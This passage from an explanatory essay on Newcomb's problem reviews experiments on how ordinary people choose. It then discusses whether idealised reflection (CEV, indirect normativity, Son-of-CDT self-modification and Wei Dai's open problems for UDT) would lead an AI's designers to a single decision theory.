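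For near-perfect prediction, however, Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, that a mind is whatever does what a mind does) the simulation would be conscious too. You then couldn't tell whether you were the person at the boxes or the simulation. In the simplest calculation, the two are equally likely. Taking both boxes gains you $1,000 if you are the person, but loses the person $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. If you would care about the person's winnings even as the simulation, CDT now recommends taking one box, because your choice may help cause the money to be there. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version.

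This is an attractive explanation of why both answers appeal to people, and it may persuade some one-boxers who were picturing a simulation all along. But it doesn't combine easily with Huttegger's peace plan. Neal counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if nothing you know, including how your deliberation is going, changes how reliable you should think the prediction is, whichever act you choose. Huttegger's deliberator ends up knowing enough that the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. The probability that the predictor is right if they take one box and the probability that it is right if they take both must then add up to one. They can't both be 99%, or even 51%, so by Neal's definition the deliberator no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

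Sjölander's proposal from the same year points the opposite way. It would judge a theory by how well a whole population would do if everyone followed it, so the one-boxers' winnings would count as evidence again. Neal extends his verdict to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where he recommends defecting, and to large elections, where he recommends staying at home. In both cases he sets aside most people's actual motives. Many evidentialists would resist both conclusions. They could also accept everything he says about simulations and still take one box when the predictor relies on statistics, which is the case originally in dispute.

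## What do ordinary people choose, and do they understand the problem?

Idealised people start out as ordinary people, so a designer who plans to defer to them might begin with what people choose before they learn decision theory. Philosophers can be bad at guessing this. When Robert Stalnaker first heard of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes seemed so obviously right to him that he expected almost everyone to do it. If they did, a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by predicting two boxes for everybody. Neal quotes Stalnaker's later admission that he was "of course factually mistaken".

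In most polls and experiments, a majority of the public takes one box. The size of that majority varies greatly, and one recent experiment found no majority for one-boxing. Many participants also seem to have answered a different question from the one philosophers argue about.

### The early results

In 1974, after Martin Gardner had discussed Newcomb's problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their choices, and 483 of them (74%) said they would take one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which reviews this early work, notes that the article included an argument for each side, so readers were partly reporting which argument they preferred. The sample was also limited to people who write to magazines about puzzles. Guardian readers were much more evenly divided in 2016, with 53.5% of 31,854 votes for one box, according to figures quoted in the lecture slides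 *Newcomb paradox again*.

Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled experiment on Newcomb's problem in 1979. It had only 19 participants. Seventeen took one box, and some of them may have thought their choice could affect a prediction that had already been made.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule this out in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their 40 participants had just answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. Of the people who had taken only the uncertain box so far, 92% had supposedly found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. On these figures, the expected score under EDT is 230 points for one box (0.92 × 250)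 and 62.5 points for both (0.17 × 250 + 20). Twenty-six participants (65%) took one box.

No such program existed, and Neal doubts that this was a real Newcomb problem. The stakes were around a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than the money. They also had little time to think, since the whole session took about 40 minutes and included dozens of earlier questions.

Shafir and Tversky thought that nobody had a good reason to take one box, because the program had already made its guess. In the prisoner's dilemmas, they had similarly found that some people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. They suggested that such people engage in quasi-magical thinking, which means acting as though your choice could influence something already settled, without believing that it can. Arad, who studies magical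 thinking about choices, describes an earlier experiment by George Quattrone and Tversky. Participants in a medical test chose actions that led to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, even though the actions obviously couldn't affect their health.

However, EDT recommends the same pattern of choices. An evidentialist takes one box only if they can't see what is in it, and cooperates with a prisoner who reasons like them only if they don't know what that prisoner chose. So we can't tell from the choices alone whether people were half-believing in magic or deliberately treating their choice as evidence. Few of the 40 are likely to have had a worked-out evidential theory, but an experimenter would have to ask about their beliefs and reasons to find out.

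### Two experiments with opposite majorities

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports new experiments that were larger than the earlier controlled ones and tested whether participants had understood the rules. In the story, a game show host offers you $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether you will take it. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1 million went into your bank account before the show; otherwise nothing did. The machine has made 2 million predictions without an error. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing. Participants earned about a dollar whatever they answered.

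In Experiment 1, 84 of 99 participants (84.8%) refused the thousand, compared with 31 of 92 (33.7%) in Experiment 2. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 51 percentage points between samples of this size.

The researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about you before you arrive and uses it to make its prediction, to discourage the idea that the future was influencing the past. They asked four comprehension questions about the payoffs instead of two. The original pair covered only the cases where the machine is right, and the new pair covered what you would win if it were wrong. They also recruited people through Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website where people do small tasks for pay.

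Because all three changed together, we can't tell from the results which one mattered. To separate them, the researchers would have needed eight groups, one for each combination. They suspect that the comprehension questions had the largest effect, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked and still found that most people took one box. The suspicion is reasonable, though the comparison is weak evidence because the 1992 experiment also differed in its participants, its stakes and the predictor's stated accuracy. To work out what you would get by refusing the thousand when the machine expected you to take it, you have to imagine going home with nothing. You may then notice that the million is either in your account or not, whatever you do now.

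It is less clear whether the extra questions removed a bias or introduced one. Asking only about correct predictions draws attention to the two outcomes that make one-boxing look good, but asking about all four gives equal prominence to two that, judging by the machine's record, almost never happen. Two-boxers will think the participants finally saw the structure of the problem, while one-boxers can complain that the questions encouraged participants to expect an error.

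These percentages also leave out most of the people who took part. The researchers excluded 244 of 343 recruits from Experiment 1 and 228 of 320 from Experiment 2, about 71% each time, for not following instructions, failing attention checks or getting a comprehension question wrong. The 71% doesn't measure how many people can't understand Newcomb's problem, because everyone also read an unrelated story about a pill, with four comprehension questions of its own. One wrong answer about either story was enough to exclude someone. A person with an 86% chance of answering each of the eight questions in Experiment 2 correctly would get them all right only about 30% of the time.

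The exclusions make it hard to say what the public thinks. The 61 people who took the thousand in Experiment 2 were two-thirds of those who passed, but only 19% of those recruited. The extra questions may also have raised the share of two-boxers by excluding people who believe that the machine can't be wrong. Such people are likely to refuse the thousand, and may also fail a question about what happens when the machine is wrong. Since the exclusion rate was almost the same in both experiments, this probably isn't the whole explanation, but the two websites may also attract different people.

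### Did the two-boxers agree with the causalists?

The researchers also tested whether two-boxers take both boxes for the reason causal decision theorists give. James Joyce distinguishes how good an act is as news from how good it is as a choice. A causal decision theorist can hope to learn that they refused the thousand, because that would mean they are almost certainly rich, and still think taking it is the better choice.

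Participants imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had decided, and said which decision they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who thinks like Joyce would prefer to learn that they had refused the thousand. Yet 9 of the 15 two-boxers in Experiment 1 and 56 of the 61 in Experiment 2 preferred to learn that they had taken it. Among one-boxers, 76 of 84 in Experiment 1 and 30 of 31 in Experiment 2 preferred to learn that they had refused it.

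Most of these two-boxers reached the causalists' verdict without drawing the causalists' distinction between good news and good choices. A more charitable explanation is that some may have thought the machine was overrated, in which case they would take the thousand and be glad to hear that they had. Others may have understood the question as asking which decision they would be prouder of. The researchers didn't ask how accurate participants thought the machine was, so we can't tell how many doubted it.

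The story about the pill tested another possible explanation for two-boxing, a general feeling that the past no longer matters. Many people would rather have a pain in their past than in their future, even if the pain is the same. If that feeling explained two-boxing, two-boxers should show this preference more often than one-boxers. The two groups showed it at similar rates, with 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers in Experiment 1, and 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers in Experiment 2.

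The researchers think many one-boxers tacitly follow a rule of thumb that things so strongly correlated must be causally connected. This resembles quasi-magical thinking but is less strange, since the rule is usually a good one. People who follow it aren't rejecting CDT, because CDT also recommends refusing the thousand if refusing helps bring about the million.

Their suspicion of a causal connection needn't even be strong. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing such a predictor should give some small probability to the hypothesis that their choice affects the money. Let r be your probability that your choice completely controls whether the million is there, and suppose that otherwise it has no effect. Refusing gains you $999,000 if you have this control and loses you $1,000 if you don't, so CDT recommends refusing when

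999,000r > 1,000(1 − r),

which simplifies to r > 0.1%. After reading about 2 million correct predictions in a row, many people would find it hard to be 99.9% sure that nothing odd is going on.

The popularity of one-boxing is therefore poor evidence that people accept EDT, and the two-boxing majority in Experiment 2 is no better evidence that they accept CDT, given what the two-boxers preferred to learn.

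### Playing for real money

Neal warns that people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they would do in a real situation. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used real but small payoffs in most of their four studies, which had 1,305 participants in total. Box A always contained $1. Participants were told that Box B contained $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. No AI actually made these predictions. Participants knew that the contents could no longer change, but they weren't told how accurate the supposed AI was.

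In Study 1, some participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and others saw a picker wheel that settled the contents at random. Study 2 compared an AI with a random generator. Some participants in its AI groups first talked with a chatbot, which asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then told them it knew what they would do. Study 3 used hypothetical everyday cases. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you would interview elsewhere, and you must now decide whether to accept an interview with another firm. Declining is equivalent to one-boxing.

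| What settled the outcome | Answers | Chose the one-box option |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: random wheel | 100 | 26% |
| Study 1: "AI" | 100 | 41% |
| Study 2: random generator | 300 | 15% |
| Study 2: "AI", no conversation | about 150 | 45% |
| Study 2: "AI", after a conversation | about 150 | 42% |
| Study 3: no prediction | 303 | 11% |
| Study 3: AI prediction | 303 | 27% |
| Study 3: human expert's prediction | 303 | 37% |

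Naito and Shirado pooled Studies 1 and 2 and found that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. (The odds are the number who take one box divided by the number who take both.) The ratio was about 2 in Study 1 and at least 4 in Study 2, so the pooled figure averages rather different results. Chatbot messages meant to seem perceptive made no detectable difference. In Study 3, human experts influenced people somewhat more than AI did, so the effect probably depends more on prediction than on AI.

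The random groups faced something close to a capability question. The wheel's result had no connection to a person's choice, so the choice gave no evidence of what was in the box, and taking the extra dollar was right under both EDT and CDT. Between 15% and 26% of people left it behind, although everyone had passed a comprehension check. Some may have wanted to gamble, or found a guaranteed dollar dull. If the same proportion of people in the AI groups of Study 2 had similar reasons, they would make up about a third of the one-boxers there.

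Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced the AI groups' earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, compared with everyone taking both boxes. About 43% of people in these groups took one box, and each gave up a dollar. The low figure assumes the AI always predicts one-boxing, so that each person could have earned $4, and the high figure assumes it always predicts two-boxing, so that each could have earned only $1. Evidentialists usually object to comparisons that hold the prediction fixed, but they have less reason to here because there was no good predictor.

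In Study 4, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted one-boxing. Participants in this group who kept taking one box always saw a correct prediction, while those who kept taking both always saw a wrong one and collected $4 a round. One-boxing stayed about as common as it had been at the start.

For the other half, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so Box B was always empty. One-boxing became less common, but 30.6% of this group still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in Study 2's random groups. By then, they had seen the AI make the same prediction four times in a row, whatever they did, so their choice was hardly evidence of its next prediction, and under EDT they should have taken both boxes. Some may have hoped to teach the AI to expect one-boxing, which would be a sensible causal reason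 to take only Box B in the early rounds but not in the last.

### Did the one-boxers think the AI was good enough?

Small payoffs make EDT harder to satisfy. With p again the predictor's accuracy, taking only Box B is worth 3p dollars, and taking both is worth 3(1 − p) + 1 dollars. EDT favours one box only when

3p > 3(1 − p) + 1,

which simplifies to 6p > 4, or p > 2/3. Naito and Shirado give the general version, p > (L + S)/(2L), where L is the uncertain prize and S is the guaranteed one. For $1 million and $1,000, it gives the familiar 0.5005.

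After choosing but before learning the result, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would match their choice if they played 100 times, starting fresh each time. The average was 62.1% for people who hadn't talked to the chatbot and 62.9% for those who had, compared with about 50% for the random generator. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so an evidentialist who shared the average participant's estimate would have taken both boxes, just as a causalist would. CDT can't easily explain the one-boxing either. With these payoffs, a causalist would take one box only if they thought the probability that their choice controls what is in the box was above one-third, rather than above 0.1%.

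An average can still include people whose choice made sense. If 30% of one-boxers thought the AI was 90% accurate and the rest thought it was no better than a coin toss, their average would be 62%, and one-boxing would fit EDT for that 30%. The question also asked only about the choice each person had made, so a one-boxer who answered 62% might have thought the AI was better at spotting two-boxers. EDT would favour one box for that person if they thought the AI identified more than about 71% of two-boxers.

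But if many participants had been reasoning in this way, one-boxers should have had noticeably more faith in the AI than two-boxers. Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between them, with or without the conversation. They suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they connected their actual choice with the choice they had expected to make. Someone who thinks the AI has predicted their plan, but that they can still depart from it, may take both boxes. A statistical model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential one. The mixed model gave an 82.6% probability that evidential reasoning was more common in the AI groups than in the random ones, but the researchers accept that this is not decisive.

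Participants' own explanations suggest that their reasoning was more mixed. One person reasoned much as an evidentialist would, saying that if the AI was highly accurate, the only way to maximise their return was to commit to Box B. Three of the six one-boxers whom Naito and Shirado quote had tried to outwit the AI, using reasoning that no decision theory supports. One of them, who had talked to the chatbot, thought it would expect them to go for the guaranteed dollar, "so I chose the other option". But if the AI expected them to take both boxes, Box B was empty, and taking it alone would get them nothing.

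The quoted two-boxers don't sound much like causal decision theorists. Several wanted to be sure of at least $1, or said they had ignored the prediction. Securing the dollar is a sound, cautious reason to take both boxes, but it isn't the dominance argument, which applies just as much when Box B is full. In Study 3, some people who chose the one-box option seem to have missed that the AI's decision was final. One said of applying for two freelance tasks that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", although the story said that the screening was over.

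Naito and Shirado chose these quotations as examples, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of reasoning was. The researchers don't think ignorance of AI explains the results, because one-boxers scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy. But someone can know about AI and still misunderstand this game. One-boxers were also more willing to take risks, as we would expect if some of them saw Box B as a gamble. Beliefs about free will and determinism made no difference.

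A real predictor might have met the two-thirds standard. The experiment in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* used participants' mouse movements to predict their choices with 73% accuracy before they chose. Some of these movements came from the decision stage, when the boxes' contents would already be fixed in a proper Newcomb problem. This accuracy is also less impressive if most participants choose the same way, since a predictor could then do well by always naming the popular choice.

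### From a first choice to a considered one

Across these studies, between about 34% and 89% of people take one box when the predictor is supposed to be good. Many participants don't appear to follow any theory consistently, and small changes in presentation may reverse the majority choice. That would leave little to start from if idealisation meant working out the theory people already follow and applying it more carefully.

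Idealisation would presumably begin by correcting people's mistakes about the case, but these corrections wouldn't all favour the same answer. A participant who took one box because they thought their choice could still fill it would lose that reason, as would one who took both because they didn't believe in the predictor. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) discusses the general difficulty that a person may give a sensible answer to a different problem from the one the experimenter set. We can't learn what that person thinks about the intended problem from that answer.

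Correcting misunderstandings may not be enough to change people's choices. An experimenter could test this by explaining the arguments and asking people to choose again. Stanovich and West credit Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky with proposing in 1974 that people become readier to accept a sound principle as they understand it better. Slovic and Tversky tested a principle that many theorists think rationality requires: if a possible event would bring you the same result whatever you choose, you should ignore that event when choosing. Many people violate this principle when choosing between gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. When Slovic and Tversky's participants read arguments for and against the principle, they found the argument against it at least as convincing, and they didn't tend to change their choices.

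More capable people don't always favour the textbook answer either. Stanovich and West gave students a problem about a taxi accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was Blue. The standard calculation puts the probability that it was Blue at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%. Students who relied mainly on the witness, answering above 70%, scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who answered close to 41%. Explaining the standard reasoning didn't move students strongly towards it. On most of the other reasoning tasks they studied, better-scoring students did come closer to the textbook answer, so more ability and better explanations lead people towards the experts' view only some of the time.

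Hardman (2001) replied to their article in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubting that this kind of evidence can decide between rival theories of rationality. His subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it", also describes how many decision theorists feel about the opposing side's argument in Newcomb's problem. But the method could at least show whether people's choices are stable once they understand the case and the arguments. The closest existing evidence comes from Gardner's readers, who had seen an argument for each answer. Of those who wrote in, 74% took one box. But nobody recorded what they would have chosen before reading the article, and people who changed their minds may have been more likely to write in.

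## Would idealised deliberation lead people to the same decision theory?

Nobody can give people a thousand years to think about Newcomb's problem, so a designer who wants to defer to idealised people needs an AI to estimate what they would say. That estimate will favour a single decision theory only if different people would reach the same one, and if each of them would reach it by any reasonable route. Neither seems likely for acausal questions in general. Both are more likely for questions about predictors and copies that an agent will meet in future than for questions about civilisations it can never affect.

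### Following a wish instead of a request

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. An AI that knows where the diamond is can easily work this out. It is far harder to work out how Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want someone to program a powerful AI. He would first need years of education, and Yudkowsky expects that versions of Fred with slightly different histories would write different programs.

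Yudkowsky proposes that such an AI should begin by acting on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would give Fred the facts he is missing and more time, take account of his wish to be a better person, and model the arguments he would have with other people. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds that arguments shouldn't count if they work by hacking a person's brain, as a hypnotic pattern of pixels might.

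Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would match, or that each person's would be clear. He suggests three measures of how much weight an extrapolation can bear:

- **Spread** is high when the result is unpredictable. A student might end up taking one box after studying with one teacher, and both after studying with another.
- **Muddle** is high when a person contradicts themselves. Someone might regret leaving $1,000 on the table but, having taken it, regret being the kind of person who never finds the million.
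- **Distance** is high when the conclusion would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. Advice to make sacrifices for a civilisation in another universe would be distant for almost everybody.

Where extrapolated people disagree, the AI would weigh how strong and clear their preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. People would need less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act, and distance and spread would weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". If the future depended on choices that humanity hadn't yet made, the AI would leave the options open. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that the attempt failed visibly and safely.

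Yudkowsky came to doubt some of these rules before he finished the essay. Requiring so much agreement could leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt, so he decided the starting design might not include the rules for weighing agreement at all.

A bias towards "no" is sensible for most questions, but acausal questions don't always have a neutral option. In the game-show version of Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer is the person who does nothing. In acausal trade, an AI that waits for humanity to agree has turned the trade down for the time being, and a partner who can predict the AI would know this.

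### Leaving decision theory to the reflection

CEV is mainly about what people want. An AI also needs a decision theory to turn wants into choices. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists decision theory among four things that an AI's designers must settle. The others are the AI's goals, how it forms beliefs, and whether people should review its plans before it acts.

Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Bostrom considers treating decision theory the same way, by telling the AI to use the theory we would choose for it after long thought. Until the AI had worked out which theory that was, it might do something irreversible, such as rewriting itself to run permanently on a flawed theory.

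*Indirect decision theory*, which Arbital files under "Paul Christiano's AI control blog", describes how such an instruction might work. Christiano starts with a function that scores possible worlds:

U(w) = how good you would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

You can't write this function down, but an AI could estimate it. The natural next step would be to have the AI choose the act a with the highest E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected score of the world given that act. This would require somebody to supply the probabilities of the possible worlds and to say what "do(a)" means, which causalists and supporters of FDT disagree about.

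Christiano avoids both tasks by scoring acts instead of worlds:

U′(a) = how good you would judge act a to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then chooses the act with the highest E[U′(a)], where the expectation reflects its uncertainty about your eventual verdict. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box scores $979,000 more than taking both if you would end up accepting EDT, and $1,000 less if you would end up accepting CDT. If the AI assigns a 10% chance to EDT and a 90% chance to CDT, taking one box scores 0.1 × 979,000 − 0.9 × 1,000, or $97,000, more on average, so the AI would take one box for you even though you would probably end up favouring two.

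This is Carl Shulman's hedging argument again. It works only if evidentialist and causalist versions of you would score acts on the same scale, and the definition of U′ doesn't ensure that they would.

Christiano admits that his move feels like a cheat, but replies that although the AI must still solve the hard computational problem, the designer no longer risks committing to the wrong philosophical definition. Acts may also be easier to judge than worlds. To evaluate a whole possible world, you might have to think for so long that you became a very different person, whereas acts are "close to home". And if we would trust a process of reflection with the whole future, we should certainly trust it to work out the consequences of what an AI does today.

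A sceptic can object that philosophical problems aren't like very long sums. We know how to work out a long sum and lack only the time, but people disagree about which procedure solves Newcomb's problem. An AI that faithfully carried out the wrong procedure would return an answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely. He thought his proposal wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

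### How a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would make some repairs to its decision theory without anyone's help, but wouldn't by default arrive at a satisfactory one. This is because it would use its existing theory to decide what counts as a repair.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its own code at 7 a.m. It knows that a predictor with 99% accuracy will read the new code at noon, fill the boxes accordingly and offer them to the agent in the evening. Because the rewrite affects the prediction, the agent expects $990,000 if it writes code that takes one box and $11,000 if it writes code that takes both. Following CDT, it therefore rewrites itself to take one box.

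A second predictor, just as accurate, could have read the original code at 6 a.m., worked out what the agent would turn itself into, and filled another pair of boxes. Nothing the agent does at 7 a.m. can affect those boxes, so CDT recommends code that takes both boxes when playing against this predictor. Over one game with each predictor, the rewritten agent would average $990,000 + $11,000, or $1,001,000, while an agent that took one box in each game would average $1,980,000.

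The new rule is usually called Son-of-CDT. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment when the CDT agent wrote the code has "magical significance" for the agent that runs it. That agent acts as though it controls predictions made from its code after that moment, but not earlier ones. Any agents it builds treat the same moment as special.

| Situation | CDT | Son-of-CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
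| Predictor reads the code after the rewrite | take both | take one | take one |
| Predictor read the original code before the rewrite | take both | take both | take one |
| Dilemma with a copy that split off after the rewrite | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Dilemma with a copy that split off before the rewrite | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Trade with a civilisation it can't affect | refuse | refuse | accept, if the link is strong enough |

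Soares and Fallenstein use copies to show how much the timing matters. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent can rewrite its own code before someone copies it, CDT recommends rewriting it to cooperate, since both copies will inherit the change and each get 2 instead of 1. If the agent can rewrite its code only after the copying, CDT recommends leaving it alone. Both copies then defect and get 1, although the agent's preferences haven't changed.

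More reflection of the same kind wouldn't lead the Son-of-CDT agent to become a one-boxer with the 6 a.m. predictor too. When it considers that change, it treats the prediction as fixed and expects only to lose $1,000. Its arithmetic is correct, and it approves of the rule it has.

This could be expensive. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident of being paid, so an agent whose original code would lead it to commit to refusing would be safe. But CDT treats the researcher's prediction from that code as beyond the agent's influence. If the virus is coming anyway, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the agent declines to commit. It might even pay $49 million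 to stop someone from making the commitment for it. Others can exploit this weakness only if they know the agent's origins, so the agent might protect itself by hiding them.

When a CDT agent rewrites its own code to follow son-of-CDT, the change makes no difference to trade with distant agents. CDT sets Δ, the strength of the link between two agents' choices, to zero everywhere. Son-of-CDT uses the real value of Δ where the link runs through the rewrite, and zero elsewhere. A civilisation that the agent can't affect can't learn anything from the new code, so the agent still has no causal reason to help it.

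Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar instability. For example, before seeing inside the transparent boxes, an EDT agent would prefer code that leaves the thousand behind. But an EDT agent can also treat the way it rewrites its code as evidence of what similar agents are doing elsewhere, including agents it can't affect, so it may choose code that trades with them. Two agents could therefore have the same goals, know the same facts and approve of their own rules, yet disagree permanently about acausal trade.

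People aren't much like these agents, because an argument can persuade a philosopher to give up CDT, while the agents change their code only when CDT implies that the change will lead to better results. Son-of-CDT is therefore a stronger objection to relying on a system's self-improvement than to relying on what a person would conclude on reflection. But it becomes relevant to people if their present theory helps determine what kind of person they would become on reflection.

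### Which idealised person?

CEV depends partly on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. As James Joyce accepts, a causalist can wish to be a one-boxer. If an AI idealises such a causalist by adding only knowledge and time, they may well keep taking both boxes. If the AI also grants their wish for a different character, they will take one box whenever the prediction is made after the change, much as a Son-of-CDT agent does. Either version could fairly be called the idealised causalist.

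Philosophers have discussed a similar difficulty for ideal-adviser theories, which say that what is good for you depends on what an idealised version of you would want for you. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must have some connection with what could motivate them and that knowing all the facts would improve their motives.

Knowing all the facts would help Fred more than it would help a decision theorist. One-boxers and two-boxers already agree about the payoffs, the predictor's record and who is likely to leave rich. Arbital compares extrapolating your values to asking a superintelligence how many grains of sand your brain would count on a beach if it thought very quickly and knew everything the superintelligence knew. The comparison works for sand because we know what counting correctly means. For Newcomb's problem, someone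 would have to specify how much weight to give a general principle such as dominance, and how much to give a strong intuition about a case such as the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two people who knew all the facts could weigh these differently.

It may not even be clear what a single person would think after idealised deliberation. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) examines the ideal of a viewpoint from which you could compare all your possible lives. You might not have one settled point of view after learning about them all, because what you learn first can change how you react to the rest.

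In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something Carlsmith can't understand, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would value the patterns too if he went through the same process, but this doesn't tell him whether the process would give him insight or just make his values alien.

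Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, but would think after reading it that it had enlightened them. Should their idealised self read it? One could ask the same about a graduate seminar in causal decision theory, or a year of reading LessWrong.

People who are allowed to choose how to reflect can be as undecided about that choice as about Newcomb's problem, and they may trust a bad method. Asking which method they would trust after reflecting doesn't help, since we would first need to know how they reflected. As Carlsmith points out, people's approval of the method they used proves little, because good brainwashing would leave them grateful for it. The Son-of-CDT agent's satisfaction with its own rule is no more reassuring. If a designer tried to pick the method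 with the best results, a causalist and an evidentialist might disagree about how to evaluate that choice too.

Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisers who have authority only if you choose to give it to them. This is reasonable advice for a person, but it leaves a designer with some of the responsibility that deferring to those selves was supposed to remove.

The designer may also have to combine the advice of many people. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) addresses this problem for theories that base moral facts on the preferences of a community of idealised advisers. If the advisers can still disagree, such a theory needs a way to combine their rankings.

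Majority voting might not produce a winner. Suppose that idealised people form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causalists who dislike ignoring what you can see | CDT | EDT | FDT |
| Evidentialists who care most about one-boxing | EDT | FDT | CDT |
| FDT supporters who dislike managing the news | FDT | CDT | EDT |

Two-thirds prefer CDT to EDT, two-thirds prefer EDT to FDT, and two-thirds prefer FDT to CDT. An AI that compared the theories in pairs could therefore reach any of the three, depending on which pair it considered first. CEV also takes into account how strong preferences are, which might break the cycle, but only if the AI could compare the strength of different people's preferences.

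### When reflection finds more problems

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT in 2009, now thinks this line of research made decision theory harder. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests philosophers might have taken more interest if FDT's supporters had said so, instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance. He lists seven major problems that he had hoped he or others would solve. He has since mostly stopped working on the subject, and as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved any of them.

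One problem concerns values that refer to the person who has them, such as wanting money for yourself. Suppose someone is about to copy you and will then offer the left-hand copy $1 at a cost of $10 to the right-hand copy. Before the copying, you would presumably care about both copies, so you want the left-hand one to refuse. Afterwards, the left-hand copy wants to accept if it is selfish. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents value whole worlds and don't care which person in them is "me". People seem to care about this, and Dai doesn't know what UDT should recommend to them.

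Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about who or where you are when several observers might have the same evidence. UDT also treats the rival approaches to it as different preferences. Dai asks whether that is correct and, if so, where the preferences come from.

Bargaining gets harder too. If two agents can predict each other, each may gain by committing first to an aggressive demand, because the other will then do better to give in. Dai calls this a commitment race and thinks it extends into "logical time", where the first agent is the one that reaches a conclusion at an earlier stage of reasoning. An agent might want to choose its policy as though it hadn't yet worked out what the other would do, but nobody knows how to make this work. Commitment races are awkward for anyone who hopes to settle decision theory by thinking for longer, since an agent that thinks too long about its rivals could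 weaken its own position. Dai adds that game theory in general is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.

He also describes a population in which CDT agents do better than FDT or UDT agents. Suppose players meet at random and can't tell one another apart, and a share f of them are FDT or UDT agents. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma, each FDT agent gets 2f on average if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they should cooperate when f is above one-half. A CDT agent among these cooperators defects and gets an average of 3f + (1 − f), or 2f + 1. With f at 90%, FDT agents average 1.8 and CDT agents average 2.8, so the "why aren't you rich?" argument favours CDT here.

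The last two problems concern the logical links on which UDT depends. The theory assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code and reason about it mathematically. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should work out which other agents are running something similar. Even an agent that has its code faces the second problem, which is what to imagine when it considers an option it won't choose. A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it gave another means asking what follows from a mathematical falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein found no fully satisfactory way to make sense of that question.

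This list counts against the idea that people who think hard enough will give up CDT and find a finished theory to replace it. Dai, who has thought about UDT for longer than almost anyone, isn't sure that it is even on the right track. Several of the problems are specific to UDT, so a causalist could take them as reasons to remain a causalist. But the list doesn't show that reflection drives people apart. Two philosophers who disagreed about Newcomb's problem might agree that all seven problems are real, and that would be progress of a kind.

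### Could people still come to agree?

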